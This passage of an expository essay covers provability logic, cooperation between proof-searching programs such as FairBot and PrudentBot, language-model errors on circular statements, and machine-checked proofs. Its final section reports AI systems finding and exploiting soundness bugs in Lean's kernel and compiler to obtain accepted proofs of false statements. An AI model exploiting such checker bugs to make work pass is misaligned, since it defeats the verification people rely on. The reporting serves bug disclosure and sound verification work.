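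The regress here also has a fixed point, which can be found without going through the steps. If everyone makes the same best choice x, then x = ⅔x, so x is 0. But choosing 0 usually loses, because the other players stop before they reach it. Using only one or two steps may therefore reflect a sensible guess about other people as well as a mental limit.

A limit of this kind doesn't explain the FairBot error either, because the audiences saw that the levels go on forever and drew the wrong conclusion from that.

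### Language models and circular statements

A recent test of language models comes closer to the FairBot problem. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, used sets of circular statements with exactly one solution, such as:

- A says that B is true.
- B says that C is false.
- C says that A is false and B is true.

Following the references never settles any of the values, because each depends on another unknown one. But suppose B is false. Then C is true, which is a contradiction because C says that B is true. So B is true, which makes C false and A true.

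Earlier studies of language models used knights-and-knaves puzzles, all of which are circular, so it was hard to tell whether circularity or general difficulty caused the errors. Bae therefore paired each of 56 circular sets with a loop-free version that had the same solution, made by replacing some references with their correct values. Four open models called the circular sets contradictory 31 percentage points more often than the loop-free versions. Their accuracy was 32% on the circular sets and 72% on the loop-free ones.

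Another version stated the same conditions as formulas, without mentioning truth. The models were even less accurate on these, at 18%, but called them contradictory much less often than the circular sets. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why the models reported contradictions. Bae concludes that the models treat a circular set as contradictory when following the references doesn't settle it. The audiences made a similar mistake when they inferred that no proof exists.

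The effect ranged from 12 to 57 points and was not statistically significant for one model. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and Bae didn't test closed models or models trained specifically to reason, so the results may not apply to current leading systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found the gap in Critch's published proof of the bounded Löb theorem.

None of these studies tested experts' judgments about what a formal system can prove, and no controlled experiment seems to have done so. The direct evidence about experts is Critch's informal polling and the mistakes in published work. Psychology provides a plausible explanation for the errors about "if", but only analogies for the regress argument, and it doesn't address the errors about provability.

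### Were the cases chosen because they are surprising?

Many of these cases are well known because they surprised people, so we can't use them to estimate how often intuition fails about self-referential systems in general. Critch and colleagues, for example, put the word "surprises" in their paper's subtitle.

First guesses are often right. FairBot defects against a program that always defects and, with a large enough budget, cooperates with one that always cooperates. Because FairBot and CUPOD are mirror images, Critch and colleagues conjectured, correctly, that the two make opposite moves when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. The researchers didn't regard this as a proof, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker.

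Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap with a formal system that treats the two moves symmetrically. Swapping the moves throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so FairBot's search succeeds exactly when CUPOD's does. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which is impossible. So both searches fail, and the conjecture is true for every budget.

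Duclaux and colleagues' main set of eight programs gives 36 pairings, counting each program against itself. In 21 of them, each program either always makes the same move or simulates its opponent, so anyone can find the result by tracing the code. The best-known surprises, FairBot against itself and CUPOD against itself, are only two of the 36. But the eight programs aren't a random sample, so these figures don't give a general error rate.

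The selection objection therefore defeats the claim that intuition about self-referential systems is *usually* wrong. It doesn't affect how we diagnose individual errors, because comparing each argument with the correct proof shows which step failed. It also doesn't help people recognise the misleading cases in advance, as the DIMCID example shows. In a fair test, people would predict the results of randomly chosen pairings before anyone knew which were surprising.

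## Calculating the answer with provability logic

People who can't tell in advance which pairings will mislead them can calculate each result. If the programs are allowed to search through proofs of any length, the calculation for FairBot, CUPOD and many related programs fits in a small table. The calculation uses *provability logic*, a formal system that keeps the symbol □ but leaves out numbers, addition and the rest of arithmetic.

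### A decidable logic of proofs

Logicians call the standard provability logic GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain letters that stand for sentences, the symbols ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the connectives of ordinary logic, and □. Besides the laws of ordinary logic, GL has necessitation, distribution and an axiom that states Löb's theorem inside the system:

□(□A → A) → □A.

Internal necessitation follows from these, so GL doesn't need a separate axiom for it.

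If GL proves a formula, PA proves every sentence you can get by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues rely on this fact to carry results from GL to PA. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976: if PA proves every such sentence, then GL proves the formula.

A computer can determine whether GL proves any given formula, but no procedure can do the same for PA and every sentence of arithmetic. If GL doesn't prove a formula, the formula fails in some finite diagram. The formula's length limits how large that diagram needs to be, so the computer can check every diagram up to that size.

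GL's fixed-point theorem applies to self-referential sentences. If we describe a sentence p by a formula that mentions p only inside a □, then some formula that doesn't mention p fits the description, and everything else that fits is equivalent to it. Henkin's description, h ↔ □h, has the solution ⊤. Gödel's, g ↔ ¬□g, has the solution ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. The theorem doesn't cover the liar, l ↔ ¬l, or the truth-teller, t ↔ t, because neither has a □. The liar has no solution, and every sentence is a solution to the truth-teller.

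### Filling in the levels

Barasz and colleagues point out that an algorithm can find the fixed point for a pair of programs using Kripke semantics, a way of evaluating formulas that the philosopher Saul Kripke developed. For our purposes it amounts to a row of levels, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with two rules:

- "Not", "and", "or" and "if" work as usual within each level.
- □X is true at a level if X is true at all lower levels.

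There is nothing below level 0, so every statement that starts with □ is true there, even □⊥. From level 1 up, □⊥ is false. If the formulas mention the programs' moves only inside a □, the moves at each level depend only on lower levels, which we have already filled in.

The values in the table always stop changing eventually. Once X has been false at some level, □X is false at every higher level, so a □ statement can change only once, from true to false. If all the □ statements have the same values at two successive levels, they keep those values at every later level. For a pair of programs whose formulas contain m different □ statements, the table therefore settles by level m, and the final values give the programs' actual moves.

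The low levels describe situations in which something is wrong with PA. At level 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At level 1, it is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. At level 2, it proves only that it proves this, and each further level adds another "PA proves that". If PA is sound, it is in none of these situations, so the persistent value is the true one. A statement that holds at *every* level, including level 0, is also provable in PA. The table separates truth from provability, which people easily confuse when they argue in words.

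### FairBot against three opponents

Let c be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". FairBot cooperates exactly if PA proves that its opponent does, so c ↔ □c.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □c | true | true | true | true |
| c | true | true | true | true |

At level 0, □c is automatically true, so c is true. That makes □c true at level 1, so c is true there too, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. Both copies therefore cooperate, and PA proves it. The table shows that the chain of dependence ends at level 0, whereas the audiences who predicted defection imagined that each proof depended on another without end.

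The answer is the same if the letter stands for defection instead of cooperation. With d for "FairBot defects against its copy", the equation becomes d ↔ ¬□¬d. At level 0, □¬d is true, so d is false. It stays false at later levels, so FairBot cooperates.

Against a program that always defects, "the opponent cooperates" is simply ⊥, so c ↔ □⊥.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
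| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| c | true | false | false | false |

FairBot defects, as anyone would expect. Less obviously, PA can't prove that it does. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that the opponent cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate too, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that PA is consistent.

When FairBot meets CUPOD, let f be "FairBot cooperates" and c be "CUPOD cooperates". CUPOD cooperates unless PA proves that FairBot defects, so the equations are f ↔ □c and c ↔ ¬□¬f.

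| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □c | true | false | false | false |
| f | true | false | false | false |
| □¬f | true | false | false | false |
| c | false | true | true | true |

The values settle at level 1, with FairBot defecting and CUPOD cooperating. Both proof searches fail, so each program plays its default move. Programs with a limited proof budget make the same moves, although proving this required a different kind of argument.

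### DIMCID against a program that always cooperates

DIMCID is the program that Critch and colleagues got wrong in their "easy" example. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Let d be "DIMCID defects". The opponent never defects, so DIMCID tries to prove ¬d → ⊥, which is equivalent to d. The equation is therefore d ↔ □d.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
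|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent defects | false | false | false | false |
| If DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects | true | true | true | true |
| DIMCID defects (d) | true | true | true | true |

This is FairBot's equation for its own copy, except that the letter now stands for defection. DIMCID defects.

The entries in the top row make no difference. At level 0 DIMCID defects whatever the opponent does, so the condition of the "if" statement is false and the statement is true. DIMCID therefore defects at level 1 and every later level, which means an unlimited DIMCID defects against every opponent. In the result Duclaux and colleagues proved for limited budgets, the budget DIMCID needs may depend on the opponent.

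Critch and colleagues introduced DIMCID to pre-empt exploitation, but with enough budget it behaves like a program that always defects. The correction also answered their open question about what happens when FairBot plays DIMCID. Both defect, because FairBot searches for a proof that DIMCID cooperates, which is false.

The paper was written to warn readers about their intuitions, but one of its answers came from intuition. Critch and colleagues could have corrected it with a method that was already eight years old and that they describe later in the same paper. The method covers DIMCID even though DIMCID reasons about its own move as well as its opponent's. Barasz and colleagues had proved that the fixed-point theorem can eliminate the references to the program's own move.

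A program can search for a proof of an "if" statement and still act sensibly. Critch and colleagues also describe CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against a constant defector, its equation is c ↔ □(c → ⊥). This makes c true at level 0 and false from level 1 on, so CIMCIC sensibly defects. Both CIMCIC's and DIMCID's "if" statements are automatically true when the program defects. DIMCID defects when it finds a proof, which makes its statement true whatever the opponent does. CIMCIC cooperates when it finds a proof, so its statement is then true only if the opponent also cooperates.

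### PrudentBot and the choice of formal system

The tables also help in designing programs. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot cooperates and earns 2 points, but it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that takes the extra point but still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. Their design, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

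A natural first draft searches for both proofs in PA. Let p be "the draft cooperates with its copy", and q be "the draft cooperates with a constant defector". As with FairBot, q is equivalent to □⊥, and p satisfies p ↔ (□p and □¬q).

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | true | false | false | false |
| □¬q | true | false | false | false |
| p | true | false | false | false |

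Two copies of the draft defect against each other. Each would defect against a constant defector, but PA can't prove this, for the same reason it can't prove that FairBot would.

PrudentBot therefore searches for the second proof in a stronger system, PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. In the equation, □¬q becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬q). The part in brackets is true at every level, because q is true only at level 0, where ¬□⊥ is false. The equation simplifies to p ↔ □p, and two PrudentBots cooperate. Against a constant cooperator, PrudentBot's cooperation is equivalent to □□⊥, which is true at levels 0 and 1 and false from level 2 on, so it defects as intended.

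Few people would guess that cooperation between two copies depends on whether one of their two searches uses PA or PA+1. Two of the researchers behind the 2014 paper wrote a program to do the calculation and used it to check the paper's results. According to Critch and colleagues, the program is fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of such agents.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter way to prove that programs of this kind cooperate. His lemma resembles Löb's theorem but has a different assumption:

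> If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* illustrates it with a group of people, where x means "everyone in the group cooperates". The group counts as *trustworthy* if □x → x holds, meaning that verifying it will cooperate is enough to ensure that it does. The assumption is then that the group cooperates if it has verified that it is trustworthy.

| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason | In words |
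|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | ordinary logic | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and distribution, line 1 | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy. |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates. |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 | It is trustworthy. |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, line 4 | It is verifiably trustworthy. |
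| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 | It cooperates. |

The proof of Löb's theorem took twice as many lines. It also needed a specially constructed sentence, Ψ, and internal necessitation, neither of which Payor's proof uses.

To apply the lemma, we need a program that satisfies its assumption. Suppose a program cooperates if and only if it can prove "if there is a proof that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If a stands for "the program cooperates" and b for "its opponent cooperates", then a ↔ □(□a → b). When the program meets its copy, a and b are the same sentence, so the lemma's assumption holds and both cooperate.

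The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that Payor's program and FairBot cooperate under equivalent conditions, although the programs look different. If PA proves b, it also proves the weaker statement □a → b, so Payor's program cooperates. Conversely, if Payor's program cooperates, PA proves □a → b. PA also proves □a, because the proof that the program found can be checked in PA, and b follows from these two statements.

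The post also asks whether *every* unexploitable program that cooperates with its copy is equivalent to FairBot, at least among programs that don't consult a third program as PrudentBot does. Calculation shows that this is only partly true. A commenter working with the AI model Claude found that it holds for conditions with no □ inside another □. Only four such conditions are unexploitable, and of these only FairBot's leads two copies to cooperate. But a program that cooperates if □□b is true, meaning that PA proves that b is provable, is also unexploitable and cooperates with its copy. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program, so the program is not equivalent to FairBot.

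The lemma also holds in a setting where Löb's theorem fails. Suppose □ means "the agent gives this a probability of at least 90%". Distribution then fails, because an agent that is 90% sure of A and 90% sure of A → B may be only 80% sure of B. But Payor's proof uses distribution only in line 2, to get from x to □x → x. Since □x → x follows logically from x, it is at least as probable. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* uses this to extend the proof to probabilistic beliefs.

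### Where the calculation can mislead

The tables describe programs that search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. Critch and colleagues were less sure, and later work supports their caution. Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot that runs both searches with the same budget k. For large k, two copies cooperate if a certain kind of consistency statement has a short enough proof, and defect otherwise. Nobody knows whether it has one. To check how the opponent behaves against a constant defector, each copy has to prove within k symbols that a search with budget k fails. The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1, but a bounded program can't do the same.

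The same gap appears when CUPOD plays CIMCIC. The table for the unlimited programs settles at level 1, with CUPOD cooperating and CIMCIC defecting. For the bounded programs, Duclaux and colleagues could only reduce the question to two unsolved ones about proof length, and three outcomes remain possible. Even where both versions give the same answer, the table doesn't show how large the budget has to be. Critch and colleagues suggest extending the computer program to report proof lengths too, but that would first require a version of GL that tracks them.

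GL also can't express every program. Barasz and colleagues call the ones it covers *modal agents*. A modal agent responds only to what it can prove about its opponent's behavior, so it treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always behave the same way. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it cooperates with its exact copy but not with a reworded version. A program that cooperates only with opponents it can prove unexploitable isn't one either, because "unexploitable" is a claim about all possible agents and GL can't express "all".

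This limit matters when a calculation seems to show that a program is safe. JustBot, another of Barasz and colleagues' examples, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. It acts exactly like FairBot, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that compares source code can easily exploit it by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everything else.

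Finally, the table is only as reliable as the translation of the code into formulas. Suppose we reason that a constant cooperator never defects, so "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is false, and we enter it as ⊥. DIMCID's equation becomes d ↔ □⊥. The table still settles at level 1 and shows DIMCID cooperating, which is the answer that Critch and colleagues gave. The calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the translation. The translator can avoid it by writing the condition in full as ¬d → ⊥ instead of simplifying it by intuition.

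## Machine-checked proofs: what they catch and what they miss

Proof assistants leave less room for translation errors like the one about DIMCID. Users define programs, formulas and proofs once, and the software checks every step from those definitions to the result.

### What the kernel checks

A user of a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) writes definitions, states a theorem and supplies a proof. The proof can come from anywhere, including a search program or a language model. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of the assistant's formal system. A fault in the software that found the proof can waste time, but it can't make a false theorem pass as long as the kernel works.

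In Lean, a short theorem looks like this:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement is between the colon and the symbol `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, which means Lean computes both sides to the same result. Anyone who trusts the kernel can skip the proof, however long it is, and read only the statement and the definitions it uses.

Readers should also check what a theorem assumes. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, and authors can add their own axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists both. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the company's model Claude proved that theorem in about eleven days in August 2026, using only these axioms and no placeholders. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post by the security company Trail of Bits,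 puts the proof's length at 13 million lines. Nobody will read them all, so confidence in the result depends on the kernel and on a theorem statement short enough to check by eye.

### The incompleteness theorems

Natarajan Shankar completed the first machine-checked proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in 1986, using a prover by Robert Boyer and J Moore. In 2005, Russell O'Connor used Coq to prove Rosser's version, which assumes only that the theory is consistent. The second incompleteness theorem had no machine-checked proof until the 2010s, when Lawrence Paulson proved it in Isabelle.

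Textbooks usually prove the first theorem in detail and then remark that PA can carry out the same argument itself. Most of the work is in justifying that remark, which requires establishing internal necessitation, □A → □□A, by showing inside the formal system that its own proof-checking operations work correctly. Paulson noted that existing proofs of the second theorem lacked detail. He followed an unusually explicit one by Stanisław Świerczkowski, which uses a theory of finite sets instead of PA. Other researchers have since extended Paulson's work to Löb's theorem.

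None of these projects found an error in Gödel's theorems, but they showed exactly what each argument assumes. Paulson's version of the second theorem covered only systems whose axioms are true, although consistency should be enough. Andrei Popescu and Dmitriy Traytel later removed this restriction. Isabelle had correctly checked Paulson's proof, but the theorem he proved was slightly weaker than the one in the textbooks, and a proof checker can't detect that kind of difference.

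### An inconsistency in Gödel's ontological argument

In one famous case, an automated prover did find an error by a leading logician. Gödel left a short argument for the existence of God, dated 1970, with axioms about "positive" properties. The axioms imply that every positive property could have an instance. Gödel also used two definitions:

- A property is an *essence* of a thing if whatever has it must also have every property of that thing.
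- A thing *necessarily exists* if each of its essences must have an instance.

One axiom states that necessary existence is positive. When Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave these axioms to the prover LEO-II, it derived a contradiction. The proof was hard to read, and the two researchers published an explanation only later, in 2016. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing can be different from itself.
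2. So "whatever is different from itself has property P" is true for every P, because there are no cases to check. Being different from itself is therefore an essence of everything.
3. A thing could then necessarily exist only if something were different from itself. So nothing could necessarily exist.
4. But necessary existence is positive, so something could have it.

The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument adds that a thing must have its own essence, which blocks the second step. Most later discussion used this version, and Gödel's omission of the requirement looked harmless. The error relies on an "if" statement that is true only because its condition is never met, and the same kind of statement misleads the agent in the five-and-ten problem. People tend to ignore such cases, whereas a prover applies the rules for "if" to every case.

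The inconsistency concerns Gödel's original axioms. Scott's are consistent, but a consistency check gives no reason to think they are true.

### The gap in the bounded Löb theorem

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) first stated the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found the gap in the published proof and proposed a repair.

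Levine doesn't describe the gap, but one of the open problems in the same paper is to establish the "internal domination" that the theorem requires. This suggests that the 2016 theorem assumes too little. It allows the limit on proof length to be any computable function f(k) that grows fast enough, but the proof seems to also need the formal system to be able to *prove* that f grows fast enough.

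A small example shows that the difference matters. Let p(k) be the statement that no number below k codes a PA proof of 0=1, and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise.

1. If PA is consistent, p(k) is always true, so f(k) = k and the limit grows as fast as FairBot's.
2. Suppose p(k) were false. Then f(k) would be 0, and no proof has 0 characters. So PA proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.
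3. The theorem would then imply that PA proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.
4. PA would thereby prove its own consistency, which is impossible if it is consistent.

So the theorem is false if it requires only that f grows, and not that PA can prove f grows. FairBot's limit is k, and PA can prove that k grows, so the result about cooperation still holds. Levine doesn't say whether Sol's objection took this form. If it did, the original mistake, which lasted ten years, was to treat a true statement as provable.

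A proof assistant would have exposed such a gap, because its kernel rejects a step that is missing a required condition. But nobody reports that a proof assistant did so here.

People who formalise published results often find missing conditions. Yang reports an example from an unrelated field, neuroscience, in *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos*. Neuroscientists often cite a theorem that a certain learning process settles down, but the usual retelling omits the assumption that certain quantities stay bounded. Without that assumption, the process can diverge. Yang checked a corrected version in Lean, with complete proofs for 12 of its 14 theorems. The other two depend on axioms that Yang states openly.

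Trying to formalise an argument can also reveal that it isn't yet a proof. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, about a conjecture in alignment theory, described working on a similar result with the model Claude Fable for about two weeks. Fable reported a proof, but when the commenter insisted on formalising it, Fable found flaws and repaired them dozens of times. The commenter eventually gave up, unsure how much of the argument was real.

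### 159,000 lines about programs that read each other

Over about two months, Duclaux and colleagues formalised the theory of FairBot, CUPOD and their relatives in about 159,000 lines of Lean, with roughly 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

About 96,000 of those lines, or 60%, prove internal necessitation with limits on proof length, the step that textbooks tend to skip. Critch and colleagues assumed a limit that was a constant multiple of the original proof's length, whereas Duclaux and colleagues prove a polynomial limit of degree 16. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the length of the proof that such a proof exists could grow like n¹⁶.

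The weaker limit is still enough for the theorem, because Löb's argument uses the step only on very short proofs, whose length depends on the number of digits in k rather than on k itself. For illustration, suppose n is the number of binary digits in k. If k has 100 digits, n¹⁶ is 10³², which is still more than k. If k has 120 digits, k is already hundreds of times larger than n¹⁶, and the ratio keeps growing as k does. With this limit, however, the budgets for which cooperation is guaranteed this way may be enormous.

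The project covers twelve programs, which gives 78 pairings, including each program against itself. The outcomes of 69 are proved in Lean. The code allows only two kinds of entry in the results table, a proved outcome or an explicitly open case, so nobody can fill a cell with a plausible guess, as happened with DIMCID. According to the paper, Löb's theorem, not Lean, refuted that example.

An earlier workshop version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, had nine programs and 45 pairings. People wrote machine-checked proofs for the pairings by hand, and an automated system then proved 40 of the 45 again without help. That fraction is an AI system's success rate on results that people had already proved, while the 69 out of 78 measures how many questions the available mathematics can settle. Better proof-writing software wouldn't necessarily change the 69.

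### Swapping the two moves in a proof

The mirror-image argument that settles FairBot against CUPOD needs a formal system that treats the two moves alike, which PA doesn't do by itself. For example, if cooperation is the number 0 and defection is the number 1, swapping them in a PA proof doesn't give another proof, because PA's axioms treat 0 and 1 differently.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore designed a system in which the exchange works. They added two symbols to PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one of the symbols is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They included this axiom in both orders, so that swapping the symbols gives another axiom. The remaining axioms don't contain the symbols, and the rules of logic apply to both in the same way. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives a valid proof with the same number of symbols.

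Swapping the move symbols in a sentence about FairBot should produce a sentence about CUPOD. This works if the sentence names FairBot by a recipe for its source code. Much like a quine's template, the recipe takes a stored text and puts one move symbol in certain places and the other in the rest, so swapping the two symbols in the recipe makes it produce the mirror-image program. The number that encodes FairBot's source code would not work as a name, because the swap leaves that number unchanged and the new sentence would still be about FairBot.

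With programs named in this way, any program and its mirror image make opposite moves when their budgets are equal. FairBot can't be exploited, so it defects against its mirror image, CUPOD, and CUPOD cooperates. The same reasoning applies when CIMCIC plays DIMDID, which defects if it can prove "if I defect, my opponent defects". CIMCIC can't be exploited either, so it defects and DIMDID cooperates.

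Most of the ingenuity here went into the definitions. Once they were right, the proof was easy. The proof applies only to this formal system and to others with the same symmetry.

### The nine undecided pairings

The open cases all involve a proof that some other search fails. AntiBot, the program that does the opposite of what it proves, shows why such proofs can be long. It defects because its search fails, but no proof within its budget shows that it defects. Proving the result of a failed search can therefore take more symbols than the search allowed.

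A program called DBot leads to the same problem in an ordinary match. It simulates its opponent's play against a constant defector, defects if the opponent would cooperate with the defector, and otherwise cooperates. FairBot defects against a constant defector because its proof search fails, so DBot cooperates with FairBot. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove within k symbols that DBot cooperates, but DBot cooperates only because FairBot's own search against the defector, also limited to k symbols, fails.

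Duclaux and colleagues connect all such cases to one question about consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". Their system can prove Con(n) for each n, since there are only finitely many proofs to examine, but a proof that examines them all is extremely long. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that even the shortest proof must have at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. If FairBot found its proof against DBot within budget k, the system could prove Con(n), for some n slightly below k, in only slightly more than k symbols.

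For each undecided pairing, Lean has therefore checked a conditional result. If FairBot finds the proof, it cooperates with DBot, and if it doesn't, it defects while DBot cooperates.

Every one of the nine pairings includes FairBot or CIMCIC. Four involve FairBot:

- FairBot against DBot
- FairBot against EBot, another program that simulates its opponent
- FairBot against DIMDID
- FairBot against the program that defects only against CUPOD

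CIMCIC's five are against CUPOD, DBot, EBot, the program that defects only against CUPOD, and the program that defects only against FairBot. FairBot and CIMCIC are the only two of the twelve that need a proof before they cooperate. This makes them unexploitable, but it also means they may defect against a program that would cooperate.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel checks that a theorem follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe what their author had in mind. Subtraction is a simple example. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so the standard library defines subtraction to give 0 whenever the true answer would be below zero. Lean therefore accepts this:

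```
example : 3 - 5 = 0 := rfl
```

Proof assistants such as Lean define subtraction on natural numbers so that 3 − 5 equals 0. This definition is documented and often convenient, but someone who models a bank balance with natural numbers could prove that no account is ever overdrawn. Levine describes a similar failure, in which a hypothetical AI tool for proving inequalities returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted.

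In the formalisation by Duclaux and colleagues, readers have to trust ten definitions. Among other things, these specify the length of a proof, how a sentence names a program, which sentence a program searches for, and what it means for a program to make a move. Checking ten definitions is far easier than checking 159,000 lines, but an error in any of them could spoil many theorems at once. For example, if length were defined as the number of lines, infinitely many proofs would have at most k lines, because a line can be arbitrarily long, and the search would no longer be finite. The actual definition counts every symbol at every step. The ten definitions also use others from Foundation, an existing Lean library for logic, so a thorough reader has to check those too.

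A correct general rule for turning a program's code into a sentence prevents the DIMCID mistake, because nobody can replace DIMCID's condition with a simpler one by intuition. But if the rule were wrong, it would be wrong for every program, and the kernel would still accept the results.

### True for an empty reason

A theorem can also be correct and useless because its conditions are never met:

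```
theorem seven (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

Lean accepts a proof that every natural number below 0 equals 7, because there are no natural numbers below 0. The same problem can be hard to see in a theorem with a dozen technical conditions, two of which contradict each other.

Safety properties are especially vulnerable to faulty definitions, because a system that does nothing often satisfies them. "FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects" is true of a FairBot with a budget of 10 characters, because it never cooperates with anyone. If a faulty definition made every proof search fail, Lean would still accept this theorem for all budgets, but it would reject the theorem that two FairBots cooperate when their budgets are large. It therefore helps to accompany a safety proof with a proof that the system sometimes does what it should. The table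 of pairings contains both kinds of result, so this mistake is unlikely there.

### From the model to a running program

Even with good definitions, a theorem describes a mathematical model. The blog post *Who watches the watchers* (2026) concerns lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Tests found no errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside it. The proofs missed one, which let an attacker make the program stop responding, because nobody had stated the relevant property as something to prove. The other let data overflow its allotted memory and was in the runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses.

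Duclaux and colleagues' theorems raise this problem differently, because the searches they describe are impractical to run. The theorems also concern programs in a small language made for the purpose, and the researchers acknowledge that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

### Bugs in the checkers themselves

All this assumes that the kernel works. In July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a machine-checked "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof had no placeholders, and Openwall (2026), a computer-security site, notes that both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it.

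The disproof was invalid. Lean users can define new data types, and for certain complicated definitions the kernel first builds a simplified version and checks that. As Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* explains, one part of the original could drop out of the simplified version, so the kernel never checked it. A malformed expression in that part was enough to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. According to Lean's own account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers released a fix to the code an hour after the report.

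Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda, according to the release notes for 28 July (Lean, 2026). The proof therefore got past two separately written checkers for different reasons.

This was one of several such bugs that summer:

| Fixed in 2026 | What went wrong | Would nanoda have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A malicious program running alongside the kernel could make it accept anything. | The notes don't say, but the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs did. |
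| 28 July | The kernel skipped part of a definition. | Yes, but Kumar's proof exploited a second bug in nanoda. |
| 21 August | The kernel's answer to "are these two expressions equal?" depended on earlier questions. | Yes. |
| 21 August | The kernel misjudged whether an expression was a proposition. | No, it accepted the same false proof. |
| 21 August | A counter overflowed on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. | Yes. |

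The error about equality arose in a design that seemed safe. The kernel's equality test never returns yes for unequal expressions, but it sometimes returns no for equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored its results and combined them. After confirming that a equals b and b equals c, it treated a and c as equal without testing them. This inference is mathematically sound, but the direct test might have returned no, so two parts of the kernel could get different answers to the same question. Lean reports that an OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to build two different proofs of a contradiction.

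AI systems helped find many of these bugs. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the one fixed on 22 July, according to Lean. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the equality bug using the company's internal models. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more cases. He thinks "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted by Openwall). Duclaux and colleagues write that a proof's origin is irrelevant to its validity. This is right in principle, but it depends on a kernel that rejects every invalid proof submitted to it. People formalising ordinary mathematics rarely trigger a kernel bug, because doing so takes a strange and carefully built definition. But a system that tries millions of variations until Lean accepts one might find a bug without anyone intending it.

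Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Machine Logic's blog post about the Collatz case. In 2020, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* that users had found about one critical bug a year in Coq.

Trail of Bits found a different kind of error in September 2026 and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can speed up a proof by running compiled code and accepting the result. For certain inputs, the mathematical definition of one text operation gave an empty string, while its compiled code returned the whole original string. Combining the two results gave a contradiction. The kernel wasn't at fault, and `#print axioms` showed an extra axiom stating that the compiled code could be trusted, but a reader who checked only that Lean accepted the proof would have missed it. Any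 proof that uses this shortcut also depends on Lean's compiler, which an attacker could in principle corrupt as Thompson described.

### Independent kernels

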